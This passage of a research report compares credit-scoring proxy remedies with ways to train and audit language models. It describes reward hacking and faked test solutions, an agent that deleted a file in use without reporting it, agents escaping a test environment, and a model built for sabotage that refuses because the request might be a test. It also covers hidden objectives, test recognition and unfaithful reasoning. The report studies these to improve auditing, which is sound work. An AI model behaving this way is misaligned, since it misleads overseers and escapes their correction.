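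State rules like New Jersey's may limit how much the federal change affects lenders' behaviour. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would probably leave their compliance programmes largely unchanged, because they still faced impact claims from states and private plaintiffs. This is more plausible for a national bank with a mortgage business than for an online lender that makes only personal loans and operates mainly in states without a clear impact test.

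### The remedies compared

The clearest documented changes are to models' inputs. For most of these remedies, there is no public evidence on whether decisions became fairer.

| Remedy | Change required or made | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest settlement, 2025 | Bans on two education variables and an immigration rule; annual tests; model inventory | The default-rate variable and immigration rule were already gone; test results are not public |
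| CompuCredit settlement, 2008 | At least $114 million in credits to customers | Customers got relief, but mostly for fees; no clear evidence of a change in scoring |
| Finnish tribunal, 2018 | One company barred from scoring people on group statistics about sex, language, age and residence | A direct ban on the method, but effects on later applicants are unknown |
| SCHUFA rulings, 2023 | Safeguards for scores that lenders rely on heavily; shorter storage of insolvency records | SCHUFA cut storage from three years to six months; effects on lending are unclear |
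| Indian rule and Google policy, from 2022 and 2023 | Loan apps may not read contacts or photos | Apps that comply lose the data; effects on approvals are unknown |
| EU consumer credit directive, 2026 | No social network data or sensitive data in credit assessments | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act | Bias checks, records and human oversight for credit scoring | Too early to tell |
| New Jersey impact rule, 2025 | Home lenders must be able to justify unequal effects | Lenders report spending on checks; a court challenge is pending |
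| US federal credit rule, 2026 | Removes the impact test and keeps the ban on intentional proxies | Too early to tell; two lawsuits are pending |

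## Keeping unwanted proxies out of general-purpose models during training

Earnest could remove the college default rate from its scorecard because the rate was a single variable with its own weight. A large language model has billions of weights and no list of variables, so its developer has to discourage unwanted proxies mainly through training data and training methods. Some of these methods resemble remedies from credit scoring. The comparisons below are this report's inferences, not the AI researchers', and each holds only in part.

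### How training rewards whatever scores well

A developer first trains a general-purpose model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Further training usually takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with approved answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

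The score is a proxy objective. Suppose a developer gives one point whenever the model's code passes the tests supplied with a problem. In 80 of 100 attempts, the model writes code to solve the problem, and 20 of these pass. In the other 20, it writes code that only returns the tests' expected answers, and 18 of these pass. The average reward is 0.38. A common procedure raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how far its reward is above or below that average. The real attempts average 0.25, which is 0.13 below the overall average, while the fake solutions average 0.9, which is 0.52 above it. Training therefore shifts the model towards faking solutions, a form of reward hacking. The procedure uses only the reward, just as a lender's fitting procedure uses only the recorded defaults.

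Supervised fine-tuning can teach the same habit if some of the approved answers contain fake solutions that nobody noticed.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

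| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that developers can do a lot about reward hacking, but the table can't show which training methods explain the differences. Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found rates between 0% and 13.9%, which varied sharply with how the models were trained after pretraining. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

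Models that learn to cheat during training may also go on to misbehave in other, more serious ways, as happened in an August 2026 Anthropic study mentioned by InternetUA.

### Filtering the training data

Deleting race from a lender's data resembles filtering a language model's training data to remove every example of an unwanted trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can survive such filtering, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with these steps:

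1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining continuations.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before, although its new training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

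Nief and colleagues think that the teacher's preference slightly alters which digits it produces, and that the student can match those digits by acquiring some of the same preference. If so, the student is fairly similar to a blind credit model. It partly reconstructs a love of cats because this helps it predict digits, much as the credit model partly reconstructs race because this helps it predict default. But a lender with group labels can measure how strongly an applicant's phone correlates with race, whereas someone reading the numbers would find nothing about cats.

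The effect is fragile, however. The researchers trained the student with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and learning a compact correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, subliminal learning disappeared.

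It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Removing the prompt that had accompanied the training data reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. That is reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights, but many people fine-tune with LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Transfer also depends on the prompt, which makes a trait easier to miss, because a developer might test the student model under one prompt and customers might use another.

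It may work better to filter data by how it changes the model than by what it appears to be about. In a 2025 study that Nief and colleagues cite, researchers identified the places in the data where the teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, the small units of text that models process. Ignoring those tokens during training eliminated the effect. This method requires access to both models.

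### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Pope and Sydnor kept the protected characteristic in the model while fitting it, then gave every applicant the same value when scoring. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction. The developer adds a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tunes the model on the original answers, and leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

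In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals.

They also trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the malicious behavior in standard tests, though the models still wrote insecure code.

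A separate paper with the same main title contains the experiment closest to the problem of proxies in credit scoring. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly. When the training prompts told the model to expect higher ratings for reviews about ambience, it regained most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. An instruction about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, helped much less.

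A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose reviews that mention ambience have ratings two points higher in the training data than their wording justifies. With no instruction, the model's predictions for these reviews are two points too low, so training teaches it to add two points for ambience. If the instruction alone makes the model add 1.5 points, only 0.5 points of error remain, so training teaches it to add only 0.5. Once the developer removes the instruction, the model adds 0.5 points for ambience instead of two.

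If this account is right, an instruction should protect better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found that the two were correlated, at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests.

The method also worked against reward hacking. Wichers and colleagues trained another small model only on code that passed the visible test without properly solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they used to ask for such code, the model became better at solving problems properly than it was before training. It presumably learned some useful skills from the code, such as how to write valid code, without learning to fake solutions.

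### Where inoculation differs from Pope and Sydnor's method

A regression calculates the group's effect from data, but an instruction only describes a behaviour, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out how much of the behaviour the instruction absorbed. Small differences in wording can matter. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

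The developer also has to know what to ask for. Discrimination law lists the protected characteristics, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might cheat.

The methods also differ after training. Pope and Sydnor's finished formula treats all applicants alike, but an inoculated model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction used in training. Tan and colleagues found that even the harmless prompt "You write secure code" could bring back the malicious behaviour.

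Later work has made this problem look more serious. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version with an invented word as the marker. With an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions similar to its training data and 0.17 on others. A prompt with the cue "quarantine" raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and "simulation" raised them to 0.43 and 0.33. Prompts that negated the original instruction often brought out the misaligned behaviour too.

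Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that whether a prompt put the model into an internal state like the one the training instruction had produced was a better predictor of danger than similar wording. Developers therefore can't identify the dangerous prompts by wording alone.

Both 2025 studies tested only supervised fine-tuning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but cites research that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the instruction also affects which answers the model produces, so asking for hacks may lead the model to produce more of them, which training then rewards.

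### Supplying the trait as a vector

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait in numerical form instead of in words. As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a vector for flattery, say, a developer averages the activations for flattering answers and subtracts the average for answers that avoid flattery. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activations h at one layer with

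h + εv,

where v is the vector and ε sets the strength. After training, the developer removes v. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, adding the vector relieves the model of the need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared steering with inoculation by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers that were deliberately "evil". To measure the side effects, they made a version of the data in which every answer was also in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. They chose settings at which the two methods blocked the capitals about equally:

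| Protection during training | "Evil" score, out of 100 | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods removed about two thirds of the unwanted "evil" behaviour and almost half of the harmless trait, the capitals. Stronger settings suppressed the "evil" behaviour almost completely but also blocked the capitals. The inoculation here used three different instructions, although a single fixed instruction protected better.

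The methods' results differed more when the model already had the trait. Grant and colleagues trained an already "evil" model on more of the same data. Steering left its score 61.0 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation with three instructions left it only 0.7 points lower.

The earlier phone example suggests why. Suppose the lender doesn't let the regression find the weight on group membership, but fixes it at k. The phone's weight is then

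0.01 + 0.4 × (0.05 − k).

If k is zero, the phone's weight is inflated to 0.03. If k is 0.05, the true effect of group membership, the phone's weight is 0.01, which is correct. If k is 0.10, the phone's weight is −0.01, which offsets the exaggerated group effect. Strong steering seems to overshoot in the same way. Grant and colleagues measured the direction in which training pushed the model's activations. Training pushed them towards the trait without protection and away from it with steering. With inoculation, it pushed them little in either direction.

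The analogy is incomplete because steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed this push. A lender can also estimate the right value of k from its data, but a developer has to try different steering strengths and test the results.

Steering one trait can also change others. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three small models on data that encouraged either flattery or invented facts. Steering against invented facts, even at the highest strength they tried, left that trait at 70% or more in every model. But the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers fell much further, such as from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on invented facts had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering largely restored them.

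That side effect was welcome, but steering against flattery raised the success rate of such attempts on a Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues trained each model only once at each strength, so small changes such as the one in Llama could be due to chance.

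### Choosing among training runs

Upstart's monitor could look for a less discriminatory model because models with similar accuracy can refuse different people. Language models also vary between training runs. In the subliminal learning experiments, for example, the strength of the effect depended heavily on which random numbers the teacher generated. A developer could therefore train several versions, audit them all and release the one with the best audit results.

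This risks selecting a model that merely passes the audit. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs produce sound models, which all pass. The other 90 produce models that cheat, but 18 of these also pass because they cheat only in situations the audit doesn't include. Nearly two thirds of the 28 models that pass are therefore models that cheat. Even if every run produced a model that cheats and that had the same 20% chance of passing, a developer who tried ten runs would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that passed.

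Lenders face a milder version of this problem, because retesting a model on new applicants will usually show whether a good result was luck. A language model can behave well on all questions of one kind and badly elsewhere, and testing it on more questions of that kind won't reveal the bad behavior. The developer needs to test it in different kinds of situations, preferably including some that played no part in choosing the model.

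*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. This training reduces misalignment in standard tests, yet the models misbehaved under several harmless system prompts. The paper did not study selection among training runs, but a developer who relied on the standard tests could easily have chosen one of these models.

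By Goodhart's law, an audit used to decide which model to release can become another proxy objective. Choosing among ten runs probably distorts the audit much less than training a model directly to pass it, which would give the training procedure thousands of opportunities to find gaps in the audit.

### Removing race and sex inside a hiring model

A developer can also change the model's internal calculations while it is in use, without changing its weights. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared this method with anti-bias instructions on a hiring task. They gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

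The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. In four open models, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. In one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

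The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

To edit the models internally, Karvonen and Marks first found a direction in the activations that separated Black from white applicants, and another that separated men from women. They used a set of artificial examples for this, not the résumés. At every layer, they then replaced the activations v with

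v − (v·u − m)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length one, v·u measures how far the activations point that way, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average was 4 for one group and 2 for the other, the edit would set everyone to 3. This resembles the scoring step in Pope and Sydnor's method.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models had apparently inferred race from the college, and the edit removed the inference before it could affect the decision.

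The edit might not help if a model had learned to favour a college directly, without representing the applicant's race. Pope and Sydnor's method would correct the weight the model gives the college, because it acts during training.

Instructions were also unreliable in other settings, including the mortgage tests in which models were told to ignore the neighbourhood. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some instructions made four of the models cheat more. For hiring, at least, the internal edit was more reliable than an instruction.

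The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had no data on how well the candidates would have done the job, so they could check whether the edited models treated the groups alike but not whether they chose better people. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model through its developer's website would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

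## Auditing general-purpose models for unwanted proxies

A credit auditor has a legal list of protected characteristics, a single decision to test, repayment records that later show who was a good risk, and some access to the lender's data and model. An auditor of a general-purpose model may have none of these. The closest case to credit is a language model that screens job or loan applications, because the auditor still has a legal list and a single decision to test, and only the model is new.

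### Changing only the name

For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main tests used 12 applications each for jobs, consumer credit and urgent medical care, and changed only the applicant's name to suggest a different race or sex. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, or ranked them in groups of four.

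An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If that were true in general, an auditor could find bias in either direction by choosing the format. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, names associated with Black Americans raised ratings by 0.047 points, about half the effect in the aid study, and the yes-or-no decisions barely differed.

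They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the aid study's (0.067 positions) only in hiring. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in medical care. To check the method's sensitivity, they planted artificial gaps in the rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from chance.

The title therefore overstates the results, though the test's design did matter. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the same rankings. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could see a preference for white candidates even if the names had no effect.

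An error in the design of one test made a rewording of the instructions seem to cut Black applicants' ratings by about a third of a point. The test had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the effect vanished when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### When a model recognises the test

A credit model has no input indicating whether an application is a test, so it calculates the price in the same way even if the lender notices, as Upstart did when it counted 26 requests with the same credit report. If changing an input leaves the score unchanged, the model didn't use that input for that applicant.

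Any signs of a test are part of the text a language model reads, so they can affect its answer. Suppose a model approves one group's applicants four percentage points less often than other applicants in ordinary use, but approves all groups at the same rate when it recognises a test. The auditor will measure an average gap of only 0.44 points if the model recognises 89% of the tests, and 3.92 points if it recognises 2%.

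Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, this time in a new session, and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of the side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the comparisons that the researchers had disguised and none of the applications shown singly.

When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question instead, the figures rose to 100% for undisguised comparisons and 70% for disguised ones. But the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of control comparisons in which all the names suggested the same race and sex, so the question seems to have prompted that answer.

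The models gave equal ranks in every comparison where the applications were identical except for the names. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer for identical applications, so this doesn't prove that the models were hiding a preference. They also gave equal ranks in every comparison where the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and their responses described those comparisons as fairness tests just as often. The study therefore can't show whether the ties resulted from recognising a test or from reading otherwise identical applications.

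In the disguised version, the four applications differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. No single request contained a matched pair, but averaging over many requests still revealed the effect of race. The disguise made the estimates less precise because differences in quality added noise. In hiring, 150 groups of applications gave a margin of error of about 0.11 positions, and the researchers needed 750 to reduce it to 0.05. Auditors can also send the two versions of an application in separate sessions.

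Asking a model whether it noticed a test requires trusting its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for signs that they had recognized a test. They trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns the activations at a point in a text into a written description, and the other has to rebuild the activations from that description alone.

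Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized it was being tested, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, recognition fell or stayed the same in all of them.

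These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude recognises that it is being tested. The descriptions sometimes invent details, and the researchers sampled only 50 points in each response. On a test involving blackmail, the method found less recognition than Claude openly expressed.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if the model has something to hide. In an abridged transcript published by Anthropic, a model that described itself as designed to sabotage the company considered whether to deploy software without authorisation. It wrote that refusing would make it look compliant if the request was a test, and might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

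### Decisions with no later outcome

Repayment records let credit auditors test calibration and profit. An employer that uses a language model to hire could record how well its recruits perform, but, like a lender, it would learn nothing about the people it rejected. When people ask a model for advice or a summary, usually no later event shows whether the answer was good.

Without data on outcomes, an auditor can show that a factor changes a model's decisions but not whether it should. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that two of Google's Gemma 3 models had loan approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when applications were written in a formal tone. This could be reasonable, since buyers at the German furniture shop who typed their names in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as others. But a formal tone could also be a proxy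 for national origin. A lender could check whether tone predicts default among people of the same origin, but these applications were synthetic, so there are no repayment records to check.

Outcome records can help auditors check whether the relationships a model has learned hold in the real world. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 small models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models that the researchers had not tampered with. Although it had described the models accurately, only 11% of these relationships held up in the records of later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen ones.

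### What the auditor can see

Upstart's monitor received the data it needed for its tests, but not the source code. Outside auditors of AI models often get less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

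How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

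This suggests that an outsider could measure approval gaps fairly well by querying a model, as credit auditors do. But the models in the fairness experiment were small classifiers with five inputs, much more like a credit model than a language model.

Access seems to matter more when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They deliberately gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the same model, explain how the training worked:

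1. Train the model on fictional documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One of them is a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and another is an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Train the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it is doing so.

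The resulting model optimized for high scores from a flawed scorer instead of helping the user, an extreme case of pursuing a proxy objective. To win, an auditor had to find this common cause, not just some of the odd habits it produced.

Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. That fits the view that access was decisive, but with one team in the second condition, the difference could also be due to skill or luck. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic built AI agents that could play it many times:

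| Auditor | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All three |
| One human team | Queries only | Failed |
| AI agent, 2025 | Chat, training data and tools for reading activations | 13% |
| Many 2025 agents with pooled findings | The same | 42% |
| AI agent, 2026 | Chat and written descriptions of activations, but no training data | 12–15% |
| AI agent, 2026 | Other tools, but no training data | Under 3% |

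The agents' 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and their 2026 figures come from a later Anthropic summary. The two sets come from different AI auditors, so they aren't directly comparable. Pooling helped in 2025 because single agents tended to fixate on an early guess.

Earlier successes depended heavily on finding the fictional documents in the training data. A real model may have no such documents, so the 12–15% success rate without training data, though low, is more relevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that agents given data from only the early stage of training did better than those given all of it. Agents with all the data usually assumed that the problem had arisen later in training, and looked in the wrong place.

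### Written reasoning and refusal notices

A language model's written reasoning, like an unchecked refusal notice, may not give the real basis for a decision. In the earlier mortgage tests, models cited credit histories they had not been given. The written reasoning can also omit a factor that affected the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for such omissions and ran it on seven models:

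1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might influence the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the factor and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The audited model decides on each version separately, and a statistical test checks whether the factor changes decisions in one direction more often than in the other.
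4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If it cites the factor in more than 30% of these cases, the search drops the factor.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A refused applicant who read that explanation would try to reduce her debts, even though they were not what changed the decision.

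Every model the researchers tested was influenced by something it usually did not mention. The unmentioned effects of race and sex all favoured minority applicants and women. Vohra and Ravikiran's mostly null results do not necessarily contradict this, because they used different models and applications, mostly turned reasoning off and varied only names, while some applications in this study stated the trait outright.

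The search probably misses some misleading reasoning. It counts a factor as mentioned even if the model says the factor is irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it. If the background affected the decision anyway, the reasoning was false, but the search would drop the case. In tests where the researchers instructed a model to use a factor secretly, the search detected 34 of 40 biases.

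Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem. QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, showed the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions as a related model that was not.

Models can also leave out how they expect to be scored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although a reward did appear in written descriptions of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted them back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the descriptions alone, because editing them changed the model's behaviour. However, the researchers warn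 that the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

### Proxies that nobody has listed

Most tests for proxies require the auditor to specify what to look for, so they cannot check for a proxy the auditor has not thought of. A paired test requires a trait to vary, the coefficient-shift test requires group labels, and Sharma's test requires both a group and an input variable.

Testing more candidate factors can reveal more proxies, but it makes each one harder to confirm. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors they test, so with 40 factors the threshold for each is 0.125%. Those 40 factors form 780 pairs, and testing every pair as well would lower the threshold to about 0.006%. Their search found some factors that earlier studies had not looked for, such as English proficiency in loan applications and Spanish ability in hiring. But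 it can find only factors that the language model proposes, and the user still has to judge whether each one is legitimate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI agent finds hidden behaviours without being told what to look for. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to confess to it, though some resisted questioning better than others.

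The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

The agent often failed even when it had good evidence. One model had learned to write code that only returned the expected test answers, a form of reward hacking. A tool for reading activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

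Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, remove part of this difficulty. They train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will pick it up more easily. They then calculate

behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training.

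Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely says it has run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. With 5% of the weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour but doesn't need to know which prompts trigger it. Examples of a related behaviour can be enough. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

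Auditors can sometimes find a proxy they hadn't listed by investigating a visible symptom. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating subtle cues as signs of the user's native language well before it began to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The cues had helped the model predict the language of the answer, much as an applicant's phone can help a blind credit model predict default. Few auditors would have listed a user's supposed native language as a proxy to check, and a less conspicuous effect might have gone unnoticed.

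A broad search also produces false alarms. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported, and 60% of those failed their test. Most of the failures were real features of the models but too small to count. However, 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

### How far the credit methods transfer

Methods for auditing credit models probably transfer well when a general-purpose model makes one kind of decision. An employer can compare approval rates, use the same list of protected characteristics and send the model thousands of altered applications. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that a language model could audit small clinical networks by querying them, so a vendor would not have to disclose its weights. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits,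 also using only queries.

The opposing view is that these methods work only because someone has already defined the problem. Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program that found all 24 planted flaws, but they already knew which three kinds to look for. The agent in *AuditBench* had no such list and failed in 42% of its attempts even with its best tool.

The second view is more convincing for open-ended uses, where the missing list seems a bigger obstacle than the missing outcomes. An auditor doesn't need repayment records to know that a model shouldn't fake its test results, but does have to think of checking for it.

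This limits what a clean audit can show. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of these with no false alarms. About 88 models pass, and about eight of those have the behaviour, so the chance that a model has it falls from 20% before the audit to about 10% if it passes. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would fall only to about 16%.
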